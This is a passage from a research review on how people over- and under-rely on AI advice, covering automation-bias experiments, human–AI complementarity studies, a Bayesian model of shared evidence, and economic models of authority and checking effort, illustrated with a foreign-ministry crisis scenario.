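The endoscopists, who did achieve complementarity, gave up right answers much more readily. They kept their answer in only 64 per cent of the cases where they were right and the advice was wrong, but they accepted the advice in 77 per cent of the cases where it was right and they were wrong. In the three other studies that failed to achieve complementarity, as in the knee study, doctors wrongly kept their own answer far more often than they wrongly gave it up. The counts were 102 against 12 for reading heart traces, 649 against 75 for judging bleeding risk in colonoscopy videos, and 350 against 61 for finding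 inflammation in capsule endoscopy.

The name "Human Correction" may have contributed to the misreading. The condition can fail because people correct too few of the AI's errors or because they overrule too many of its right answers. A ministry that knew only that the condition had failed might tell its staff to challenge the software more often, which would probably have made decisions worse in these four studies.

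The outcome is still linked to the AI's strength. The AI was better than the doctors in all four failures, and the doctors were better in all three successes, though by only one percentage point in one of them, a study of spinal X-rays. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in their 2024 data. A more accurate AI makes fewer errors for a person to catch and gives more right answers for a person to reject, which can explain the pattern without any loss of willpower. A dominance trap could also develop over months of use, as people put less effort into their first judgement. These studies could not rule that out, because they required a judgement before showing the advice.

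A person with an AI can decide better than either alone even if the person often rejects right advice. In a study of ulcerative colitis, when doctors' first answers were wrong, they rejected right advice from the AI 345 times and accepted it only 174 times. Yet the doctors' final decisions were right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for their first judgements and 80 per cent for the AI. They kept a right answer despite wrong advice 494 times, which was enough to put them ahead of the AI.

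### When both rely on the same evidence

Broken-leg cases arise when a person knows something that the AI does not. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, analyse how much this matters. In one of their examples, a disease affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each flag 70 per cent of sick patients and 1 per cent of healthy ones. A flag from either alone raises the chance of disease to only 6.5 per cent, because far more people are healthy than sick. If the doctor and the AI use separate evidence and both flag a patient, the chance is 83 per cent.

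But if both flags come from the same blood test and always appear together, the second adds nothing and the chance is still 6.5 per cent. A doctor who takes the AI's flag as independent confirmation will put the chance at 83 per cent. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect. Coups and surprise attacks are also rare, so a desk officer and a program that both rely on the same misleading cable could produce the same kind of false confirmation.

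Their general model concerns an unknown quantity, such as the number of days until the airport closes. The world contains many small clues to it. The person averages some of them and the AI averages others, perhaps including some that the person has. The model has four quantities:

- τ₀ is the precision of what everyone knows beforehand. Precision is one divided by the variance of the error, so a higher figure means a better estimate.
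- τH is the precision of the person's own clues.
- τA is the precision of the AI's clues, which stands for its capability.
- λ is the overlap, the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

The loss is the average squared error. It is 1/(τ₀ + τH) for the person alone and 1/(τ₀ + τA) for the AI alone. For a person who takes the AI's advice but ignores the overlap between their clues, it is 1/T + 2λτA/T², where T = τ₀ + τH + τA. The second term is the extra error from overlap, which arises because the AI adds less new information and the person counts shared clues twice.

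Advice makes this person better off only if τA > (2λ − 1)(τ₀ + τH). When less than half of the AI's clues are familiar, the right-hand side is negative, so any AI helps. When more than half are familiar, an AI too weak to meet this condition does harm, which Amin and colleagues call impairment. The AI alone beats the pair, which they call automation, once 2λτA(τ₀ + τA) > τH(τ₀ + τH + τA). Between impairment and automation is complementarity, where the pair decides better than either alone.

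The following table sets τ₀ and τH to 1, so an AI with a capability of 1 is exactly as good as the person.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | Capability below 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| 67% | Below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| 85% | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

With these values, complementarity is impossible once the overlap exceeds 75 per cent. At lower levels of overlap, as the AI improves, the pair first becomes better than either alone and later becomes worse than the AI alone. The AI eventually overtakes the pair wherever there is some overlap, because the left side of the automation condition grows with the square of τA and the right side only in proportion to τA.

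The person makes the decision worse only because of correlation neglect. Someone who correctly accounted for the evidence they share with the AI would never do worse with its advice than without it, and would improve on the AI if they had any relevant information it lacked. Amin and colleagues therefore recommend training people to recognise shared evidence and training AI systems to predict what people miss.

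The model is a theoretical argument, not a test on real decisions. It covers one kind of mistake, and it assumes that decision-makers give the AI as much weight as it would deserve if its evidence were separate from their own. The radiologists in the knee study did nearly the opposite. The model also assumes that the overlap stays roughly the same as the AI improves, which would be wrong if, for example, a ministry gave its program access to satellite images.

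The model suggests that an official's time is best spent looking for information the program lacks. A desk officer who reads only reports that the program has also read adds no new clues, and in the model the program alone then does better than the two together. A telephone call to the airport's fuel supplier might help more than another hour with the database.

### Tests across many kinds of task

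Most experiments on joint decisions use a single narrow task. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, assembled 1,886 questions from nine existing sets, covering science, fact-finding, reasoning, long texts and deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model that newer ones have overtaken, answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. More than 420 people recruited online, none chosen for expertise, answered the same questions, with three to five people answering each one.

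Xu and colleagues left one set of questions out of their tests of combined answers because the model was almost perfect on it. They used 40 per cent of the remaining questions to tune their methods and tested them on the other 952. The most common human answer was right 49.9 per cent of the time and the model's answer 68.9 per cent. The best of several automatic rules for choosing between the two answers, based on the reported confidence in each, was right 69.3 per cent of the time.

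That gain of 0.4 points amounts to about four questions, and the study had roughly a one in twenty chance of detecting an effect so small. There was little to gain, because people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of the questions. Those questions were also hard to identify, because the model was often just as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The rules therefore kept the model's answer at least 93 per cent of the time.

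Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the questions on which the model was least confident. One method showed them the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On 122 test questions, individual accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the model's 37.7. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, a gain that could be due to chance. People improved mainly by adopting good advice, and there was little sign that they got better at catching errors.

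The other method split each question into smaller ones, about nine on average, and gave people the ones the model was unsure about. This helped with long texts and web searches but failed completely on deception. When asked whether the AI in a conversation about gardening was behaving suspiciously, the model produced sub-questions about gardening, so nobody got to consider the suspicious behaviour. Dividing the work may well be promising, as Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 data suggest, but whoever divides it also decides which questions people consider.

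In their follow-up on AI safety questions, Shi and colleagues found that people's errors correlated less with a model's (0.41) than two models' errors did with each other (0.60). Someone who always chose the right answer when either source gave it could score 78 to 79 per cent by combining people with one model, but only 75 per cent by combining the two models. Even people who are no more accurate than a model can therefore be more useful as a second opinion than another model. The size of the possible gain partly reflects the choice of tasks, since Shi and colleagues looked for ones on which a model scored below 70 per cent.

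Much of this advantage disappeared when people saw up to three suggestions from the model, even though these came in random order with no sign of which one the model ranked highest. When the top-ranked suggestion was wrong and another was right, people who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11 per cent of the time on one set of questions and 16 per cent on another, which is worse than picking at random. The wrong answer that the model ranked highest apparently looked more plausible to people too. If a minister chooses among three options from a chatbot, hiding the chatbot's ranking may therefore not make the choice independent of it.

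### As the AI gets better

Complementarity becomes harder to achieve as an AI improves, even if the person's skill stays the same. Suppose an official and a program disagree in 100 cases, each with two possible answers, and the official wrongly rejects one in ten of the program's right answers. To match the program's accuracy, the official has to catch at least as many of its errors as the number of right answers they reject.

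| Program right, out of 100 disagreements | Right answers the official rejects | Program errors to catch | Share the official must catch to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 40 | 15% |
| 80 | 8 | 20 | 40% |
| 90 | 9 | 10 | 90% |
| 95 | 9.5 | 5 | Impossible |

An official who catches half of the program's errors improves on its results in the first two rows and worsens them in the last two. To keep improving on the program, the official would have to intervene less often and more selectively. The radiologists in the knee study were far from doing this. They rejected 84 per cent of the correct advice they received when their own answer was wrong.

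A better signal of when the AI is wrong would help the pair outperform either alone. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), participants worked with AI systems that were each right 66 per cent of the time but differed in how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The better the AI's confidence did this, the more often the pair outperformed both the person and the AI. On a scale of this ability where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a rise of 0.1 went with a gain of about two percentage points over the better of the two. Buyers who compare AI systems only by accuracy would miss this difference.

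People can improve too, and the help they need may change as they do. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had the same pool of people check facts in successive rounds. Their accuracy without help rose from 75.1 per cent in the first round to 82.7 per cent in the third. Showing them evidence gathered by the AI had been the most useful form of help, but it no longer made a detectable difference. Showing them the AI's verdicts and confidence made them less accurate than they were without help.

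Yet these practised fact-checkers and the AI did better combined than either did alone. A rule, rather than the fact-checkers, chose between their answers and the AI's according to confidence, and the chosen answers were right 90.3 per cent of the time.

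## Why do people follow wrong advice and reject right advice?

The radiologists in the knee study rejected 84 per cent of the right advice that could have corrected them, while the students in Skitka's flight simulation followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions they received. Both groups could have done better, since the radiologists could look at the scan again and the students had gauges that were always accurate. Researchers mostly explain over-reliance by how people look for information, and under-reliance by how people regard their own answer and react to a system's mistakes.

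### Letting the machine do the looking

Much of the early research on automation bias took place in simulated cockpits. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka proposed that people use an automated aid as a shortcut instead of searching for information themselves. The aid is usually right, and relying on it takes less effort than reading every dial.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised "glass" cockpits fly simulated flights that gave them opportunities for errors of both omission and commission. Varying how far the pilots had to account for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this does not show that the feeling caused the checking. The study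 does suggest that a ministry cannot count on a minister to check a briefing just because the minister is formally responsible for the decision.

When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they also tended to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. Officials could make the same mistake if an inquiry asked them what they had checked before a decision.

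In Skitka's experiment with eighty students, those without an aid missed almost none of the events that the aid failed to announce to the others. This helps to rule out general carelessness as the explanation for errors of omission. Errors of commission were also widespread among the aided students. Only one followed none of the aid's six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

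Throughout the task, the students had to use a joystick to keep a moving target lined up while watching the gauges and a map. Those with the aid monitored less, but they did no better at the joystick task, where any freed attention might have helped, and they found the work just as difficult as the others did.

In another experiment, adding a co-pilot made no significant difference to how many events people missed or how many wrong instructions they followed. Forty-eight students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs, with a co-pilot who helped to watch for events while doing multiplication problems. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Of the remedies Skitka tried, only training about these particular errors had an effect, and only on errors of commission.

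### Ignoring the gauges, or never looking at them

A student who follows a wrong instruction may have discounted the gauges or never looked at them. To find out which, Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which they were flying a twin-engine plane, heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in the first engine, while the gauges showed that the second was failing. The students made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, and each time they read how reliable the computer and the gauges were.

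Skitka scored each choice as +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students as a group did not favor the computer, and they mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. A similar scenario about a car that might be overheating, with 69 other students, averaged −0.01. Skitka concluded that people make errors of commission mainly because they fail to check, since the bias disappeared once both sources were equally visible.

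This evidence is indirect, because the students read exact reliability figures that a real cockpit would not supply, and they had no joystick to manage. The average also hides differences between students. In the aircraft scenario, the scores clustered on either side of zero, so some students leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges. Those who scored as more closed-minded on a personality test leaned slightly more towards the computer.

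Belief in the machine's superiority also plays a part, though perhaps a smaller one than the phrase suggests. In the flight simulation, students who made more errors were more likely to say that the aid had made them more accurate and had let them off-load responsibility. They answered after the flights, so these beliefs may have been a result of relying on the aid. The aided students also underestimated its accuracy, judging on average that it was right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94 per cent. A ministry that warned its staff about a program's error rate might therefore find that they already knew about the errors and still did not check other sources.

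### Why reliable systems produce more automation bias

People made significantly more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, according to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026).

One likely reason people follow wrong advice is that checking a good system rarely turns up an error. If a desk officer takes twenty minutes to check each of a program's ratings, and one rating in ten is wrong, the officer will find an error every three hours and twenty minutes on average. If one in a hundred is wrong, finding an error takes more than thirty-three hours. Raees and Papangelis describe research in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and are less likely to over-rely on AI when a mistake would have serious consequences, as with an unprofessional email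 to a boss, than when little depends on the answer, as with judging the mood of a tweet.

More automation bias does not necessarily lead to more bad decisions. If a program makes ten errors in a hundred ratings and the officer catches six, four remain. If a better program makes two errors in a hundred and the officer catches neither, only two remain, even though the officer now follows all of the wrong advice instead of 40 per cent of it.

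The habit becomes dangerous when conditions change. A program might rate embassies correctly for three quiet years, and the crisis desk would learn that checking is a waste of time. If a mutiny unlike anything in the program's data then broke out, the desk would be least inclined to check the ratings when they were most likely to be wrong.

### Why people turn down right advice

Seeing a usually reliable system fail can put people off it, according to earlier research cited in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reaction in trivia tournaments where each team had AI teammates and could silence them. During a question about a work showing a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, one AI player interrupted and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 per cent confidence. The correct answer was Christ,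 and the team immediately asked to silence the AI for the rest of the game.

An AI player's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team would silence it, and eight of the nine teams gained points by doing so. But their timing was poor. In hindsight, 73 per cent of these decisions came too late and only 18 per cent too early, but the early ones came about ten questions too soon in a game of twenty. Early experience contributed to both kinds of error, as teams often tolerated a bad AI player for a while and occasionally silenced a useful one after a few mistakes.

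Horowitz and Kahn cite an experiment by Chong and colleagues in which participants' self-confidence strongly affected whether they accepted an AI's suggestions. High self-confidence can lead people to reject good advice. People with low self-confidence may blame themselves for the AI's mistakes and then rely even more on a system that is performing badly.

Someone who rejects an AI's advice may not be averse to algorithms, because they might have rejected the same advice from a colleague. An experiment can distinguish aversion to algorithms from a general reluctance to take advice only if some participants receive identical advice from a person. The two main security experiments on this subject both did this.

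### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly a thousand each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were nationally representative except in China and Russia, where they represented adults in cities. Participants learned to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft, seeing each for seven or ten seconds with some features partly or completely hidden.

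After each answer, most participants received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. They read that the source had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still being tested and trained. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. In a ninth of the rounds, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

Horowitz and Kahn expected that people who knew nothing about AI would be wary of it, people who knew a little would overestimate both their own understanding and the AI, and people who knew a lot would rely on it about the right amount. This is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners are overconfident because they don't realize how much they don't know. To test this prediction, Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using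 it into one score.

As predicted, the chance that people switched their answer after advice from the AI rose and then fell as their scores increased. It was 20 per cent for people with the lowest scores, 25 per cent in the middle of the range and 16 per cent at the top.

Other results fit the explanations above. People who got every practice round right switched in about 18 per cent of AI-advised rounds, compared with over 25 per cent for people who got none right. Switching was also three or four percentage points more common in the harder rounds, where people had more reason to doubt their own judgement. People with below-average trust in AI paid little attention to whether the algorithm had been extensively tested, whereas people with more trust switched more often if it had.

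The curve shows how often people switched, regardless of whether the advice was right. A person who switches in 16 per cent of rounds may be choosing the right rounds or may just be stubborn. Horowitz and Kahn found some evidence that, among people who had done poorly in practice, those who knew more about AI made better choices. Of the switches that changed whether a person was right, about half were from a wrong answer to a right one among those who knew least about AI, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those who knew most. The top of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly.

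Another difficulty is that the experimenters randomised the advice, so it was right only half the time, no better than a coin toss on a task with two possible answers. Participants did little better, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds. Someone who rejected right advice was under-relying on the AI in that round, but the AI's overall accuracy gave nobody a reason to follow it. Participants could not easily have known this, since the text described some of the algorithms as extensively tested.

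### The West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets in a compulsory course on international relations, and 236 completed the experiment. They compared these cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

To measure errors, they used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could work out the right answer for themselves. These were the results when the advice came from the AI:

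| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong recommendation | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch after a right recommendation | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Predicted chance of following wrong advice, when the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The percentages for wrong advice in the second and fourth rows differ mainly because they have different denominators. Those in the second row are shares of all the counted trials, including those in which the advice was right. Those in the fourth row come from a statistical model of only the 870 trials in which the advice was wrong, about half as many, so they are roughly twice as high. By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians.

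The figures for rejecting right advice are much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues describe counting only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals are too large for that. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and AI advice came in four rounds out of nine, so there should be about 524 AI-advised trials in total. The table has 516. The advice was right in about half of them, or 258, and the cadets did not switch in 229 of those.

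The 44 per cent probably includes many cases in which cadets already agreed with the right advice, so it does not show that they rejected right advice eleven times as often as they followed wrong advice. If all 229 cases were rejections, the cadets would have turned down nearly nine in ten right recommendations. But they had got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, so many of them must have begun with the right answer and had nothing to change.

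Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep their own answer because they are confident in it or because they distrust the AI. The comparison with human advice points towards confidence, since both cadets and the matched civilians switched about as often for a human analyst as for the AI. In the full nine-country sample, people switched most often for a well-tested human analyst, but they preferred the algorithm when the source was still in testing. Much of what looks like algorithm aversion in these experiments may be a general reluctance to change one's answer.

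The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often is more robust, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may have helped, but accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians did. They were also more sceptical of it: slightly more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while civilians agreed by a wide margin. Cadets switched almost twice as often for a well-tested source as for one still in testing, a difference that barely affected the civilians. Yet in the statistical model, being a cadet predicted who would follow wrong advice, while knowledge of AI, beliefs about it and practice scores did not.

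Cadets differed from the civilians in many other ways. They were better at the task, scoring 77 per cent when practising against the civilians' 52 per cent. Among the cadets, 72 per cent were men, compared with 43 per cent of the civilians. The cadets all attended one American academy and earned a little course credit for taking part. The civilians had answered three years earlier, in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap should not matter because recognising an aircraft takes no knowledge of AI. Their argument addresses people's ability to do the task, but people's readiness to believe a computer could still have changed.

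Conditions in the classroom survey were also very different from those in a command post. The participants were cadets, not serving officers, and their mistakes had no consequences for them. The experiment could not measure errors of omission either, because a round without advice ended with the first answer. It therefore does not test whether soldiers would miss events when their aid gives no alert, as Skitka's students often did.

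### When the advice is a paragraph

The aircraft recommendation was a single word, friendly or enemy. A chatbot also gives reasons, which could help people catch its mistakes or make them more convincing. Gor and colleagues studied this with 23 experienced trivia players, who formed nine teams and drafted AI teammates from a pool of 16. Each AI teammate used one or more large language models, such as GPT-4.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken. On 1,440 occasions, a team agreed on an answer, saw two AI teammates' answers, confidence levels and written explanations, and then gave a final answer.

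Gor and colleagues found that the teams' first answers were right 43 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for an AI teammate picked at random and 82 per cent for the teams' final answers. Teams switched from a right answer to a wrong one from the AI in only 1.7 per cent of the cases where that could have happened. They did not adopt a right answer from the AI in 3.9 per cent of the cases where it would have helped.

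These low rates leave out cases in which the team had no answer of its own or little confidence in it, which is when a chatbot's errors are hardest to catch. These made up about half of all cases. The team adopted an AI answer in 96 per cent of them, and the AI was wrong in roughly a quarter. By a rough calculation, the team therefore followed wrong advice in about one decision in eight because it had nothing better. The 1.7 per cent does not include these decisions because the team did not give up a right answer. An official who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar province also has little or no knowledge to check the answer against.

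When the team and the AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence was close to useless for telling which of them was right. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI teammate reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong, and answered carbon with 93 per cent confidence. The other correctly answered nitrogen with 87 per cent confidence. The team had already said nitrogen and kept that answer.

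Teams were more likely to follow AI advice when their two AI teammates agreed. They switched to the right answer 82 per cent of the time when both AI teammates gave it, but only 45 per cent of the time when just one did. Agreement could also mislead teams. When one AI teammate shared the team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5 per cent of the time. When both AI teammates agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up a right one more than 10 per cent of the time. A minister who consults two chatbots could be misled in the same way.

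Gor and colleagues also compared the explanations that accompanied right answers with those that teams chose to believe. The best signs of a right answer were that the explanation addressed what the question was asking and that its reasoning held together. Teams were swayed more by surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations. Pointing to specific evidence in the question was the only feature that ranked highly both as a sign of a right answer and as an influence on teams. A trivia player can check such a reference at once because the question is in front of them, but a desk officer who reads that "diplomatic sources" expect a ceasefire would have to find out whether those sources exist.

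These experts enjoyed the task, got prompt feedback and improved with practice. When their AI teammates disagreed, the teams' rate of picking the right one rose from 27 to 75 per cent over the tournament. By contrast, the people who answered Shi and colleagues' AI safety questions were worse at catching a model's errors when they saw its reasons.

Experience with a chatbot may also be a poor guide to its next answer. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the abilities of leading AI systems "jagged", because a system can do well on some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. People can usually assume that a human adviser who can explain a treaty can also count its signatories, but the same assumption about a chatbot may be wrong.

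### Which error is more common?

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers count. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 experiments they reviewed compare only the final decision with the advice. If both are wrong, this counts as over-reliance, even if the person held the wrong answer before seeing the advice. Ten others count only cases in which the first answer and the advice differed. (The remaining two use a third scheme, in which a helpful switch to right advice is "beneficial over-reliance".) Applying the two main methods to the knee study gives opposite impressions of the same radiologists:

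| Method | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision against the advice | 103 of 306 (34%) | 249 of 1,242 (20%) |
| Only where first answer and advice differed | 21 of 223 (9%) | 238 of 284 (84%) |

Over-reliance has the higher rate by the first method, but under-reliance is far more common by the second. The second method better measures the advice's effect because it leaves out the 82 cases in which the radiologist and the AI had independently made the same mistake.

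Whether over-reliance or under-reliance is more common also depends on how accurate the person and the program are. Suppose an officer is right 70 per cent of the time, a program is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. In a hundred cases with two possible answers, on average only the officer will be right in 7 and only the program in 27. If the officer settles every disagreement by tossing a coin, there will be on average 3.5 cases of over-reliance and 13.5 of under-reliance. If the officer is instead right 80 per cent of the time and the program 60 per cent, the same method produces on average 16 cases of over-reliance and 6 of under-reliance. A coin has no bias for or against machines, so the more common error can simply reflect which party is better at the task.

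People's behaviour also seems to depend on whether they have committed to an answer before the advice arrives. The radiologists had done so and mostly kept their answers, while Skitka's students had not and mostly did what the aid told them. The two studies differed in many other ways, so they do not prove that the order caused the difference in behaviour. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for an answer first and 20 used people without expertise in the task. If committing to an answer makes people stick to it, this research will tend to understate how often people over-rely on advice that reaches them before they have thought about the question.

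In the embassy case, the ministry could therefore reject right advice and follow wrong advice from the same program on the same night. The ambassador has lived in the country for three years, expects the mutiny to collapse and has seen the program raise a false alarm, so they are likely to dismiss a correct warning. The minister's greater risk is following a wrong recommendation, because they have no view of their own, have ten minutes to read two pages and cannot see what the program left out.

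## How can reliance change who decides when the same person signs?

A minister with ten minutes to read a two-page note can still refuse to sign it, but usually doesn't know enough to choose something better. Economists analysed this problem in companies and governments long before officials began taking advice from chatbots.

### Why people sign what they cannot judge

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) introduced the distinction between formal authority and real authority, which is effective control over a decision. They argue that real authority tends to go to whoever holds the relevant information. In their model, a superior and a subordinate face several projects that look identical until somebody investigates. At least one would be disastrous, so neither will pick blindly. The superior has probability E of learning each project's payoffs, and the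 subordinate has probability e.

An informed superior picks the project they like best, which is worth B to them. An uninformed one can reject the subordinate's proposal but has nothing better to replace it with. That proposal is the subordinate's own favourite and is worth αB to the superior on average, where α is at most 1 and measures how closely their interests match. Leaving aside the cost of investigating, the superior can therefore expect EB + (1 − E)eαB.

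Suppose a minister masters 20 per cent of the decisions that reach the office, the staff master 90 per cent, and α is 0.7. Out of a hundred decisions, the minister makes 20 on their own judgement, the staff in effect make 72, and nobody knows enough to act on the other 8. If B is 1, the minister gains 0.20 from the first group and 0.50 from the second, averaged over all hundred decisions. A minister who signed only what they had mastered would lose the second gain, which is about 70 per cent of the total. Aghion and Tirole use "rubber-stamping" to mean signing what only the staff have mastered, and in their model it is the best a poorly informed superior can do.

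A superior who supervises more people or has to decide faster investigates less, and so loses real authority while keeping full formal authority. Aghion and Tirole write that a country's president "really controls only a small number" of the executive branch's decisions.

Formal authority still gives an uninformed superior some leverage. If one of the possible projects would do harm, the superior can refuse to sign until the subordinate shows, with evidence the superior can verify, that the proposed project is not the harmful one. For example, a minister could insist on seeing the airport's fuel records before approving flights. This method fails if the only evidence is a chatbot's paragraph that nobody can trace to a source.

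*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI, arguing that a system can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers still sign. Saying that a system has authority is shorthand for saying that its output settles the decision and that control lies with whoever chose its data, instructions and settings, or with nobody if its leanings are accidental.

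### What a better program does to a person's effort

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) rebuilds the 1997 model with three parties. In a foreign ministry, these could be the ministry, a desk officer and a program. The ministry gives the final say to either the officer or the program. The program finds the ministry's best option with probability E and without effort. The officer has a probability e of learning what every option would bring, and must work harder to raise it.

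If the officer has the final say and has done the work, they choose their own favourite, which is worth b to them. If they have not found the answer, they accept the program's proposal, which is worth somewhat less, βb. The officer's reward for extra effort is therefore (1 − Eβ)b, the value of their own favourite minus what they could expect from the program without that effort. As the program improves, this reward shrinks and the officer works less, a danger Athey and colleagues describe as falling "asleep at the wheel". If the program has the final say, the reward is only (1 − E)b, because the officer's findings matter only when the program has none.

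In the simplest version of the model, the officer's chance of finding the answer equals 1 − Eβ. The table sets β to 0.8 and shows whose answer determines the outcome in a hundred decisions where the officer has the final say.

| Program finds the best option | Settled by the officer's own work | Settled by the program's proposal | No action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84 | 3 | 13 |
| 50% | 60 | 20 | 20 |
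| 90% | 28 | 65 | 7 |

The ministry's rules are the same in the last row as in the first, although the number of decisions the program settles has risen from 3 to 65.

A mediocre program can leave the ministry worse off than no program. Suppose the officer's favourite is worth 0.8 to the ministry and the best option is worth 1. Without a program, the ministry gets 0.8. With one that finds the best option 40 per cent of the time, it gets 0.67, because the officer slackens by more than the program contributes. Only a program that succeeds more than 80 per cent of the time improves on having none. The example overstates the officer's ability by assuming that the officer always finds the answer when working alone, but a smaller effect of the same kind could remain under less extreme assumptions.

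Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation that needs its staff to keep thinking may do well to use "unreliable" AI, meaning a less reliable program than it could get. It may even do well to use "antagonistic" AI, whose proposals staff dislike and will work harder to avoid. A foreign ministry would struggle to defend either choice at an inquiry.

Some experimental evidence supports the effect on effort. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations some of them received. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on the CVs, and their assessments were less accurate than those of recruiters with the worse AI. However, the recruiters probably had little to lose from a bad choice, and how much an official stands to lose affects whether checking is worthwhile.

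### When checking stops paying

Suppose an official must decide whether to check a piece of advice before passing it on. A check is worthwhile if

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss from the error > cost of checking.

Suppose an official's checks catch 60 per cent of the program's errors, an uncaught error does 100 units of harm, and a check takes effort equivalent to 1 unit of harm. If the program is wrong 5 per cent of the time, a check prevents 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3 units of harm on average, so it is worth making. At an error rate of 1 per cent, a check prevents only 0.6 units, which is less than the effort it takes. The official should stop checking once the error rate falls below 1/60, or about 1.7 per cent.

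The minister then loses some of the benefit of improvements to the program. When 4 per cent of the program's answers are wrong, the official checks everything and catches 60 per cent of the errors, so 1.6 per cent of the answers the minister receives are wrong. If the program's error rate falls to 1.6 per cent, the official stops checking, which saves the official's time but leaves the minister with as many wrong answers as before.

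*Counting the Bandages* (2026) models people who vary how long they check instead of either checking or not. It predicts that, as long as people still check at all, a better AI model will not reduce the errors they miss. Making the output easier to verify, for instance by attaching sources, should reduce both those errors and the time spent checking. The paper also notes that people have to estimate the AI model's error rate by auditing drafts, so an official who stops checking also stops learning whether that was wise.

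Checking is more worthwhile when the stakes are higher. If an error causes a loss of 10,000, a check at a 1 per cent error rate saves 60 on average, and the official should check until the error rate falls below about 0.017 per cent. A sensible official would therefore check only the grave items, but they need to know which those are before they check. Suppose 999 items out of a thousand would each cause a loss of 100 if wrong, one would cause a loss of 10,000, and all of them look alike. The average loss from an error is then about 110, so a check saves 0.66, which is too little to justify checking, and the official approves the grave item unchecked along with the rest. In the embassy case, the message about the airport's fuel looked like any other line of local news.

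The official may also bear only part of the loss. If they feel only a hundredth of a loss of 10,000, they will treat it as a loss of 100, and at a 1 per cent error rate they will not check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to managing AI that writes software, likewise argues that a shallow code review becomes the rational response, even for someone who means to be careful, when the consequences of a missed fault feel remote.

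Officials may become less likely to catch an error as errors become rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which supervisors need higher pay to stay vigilant as the AI becomes more accurate. If the official's catch rate drops from 60 to 30 per cent, checking stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below 3.3 per cent, instead of 1.7 per cent.

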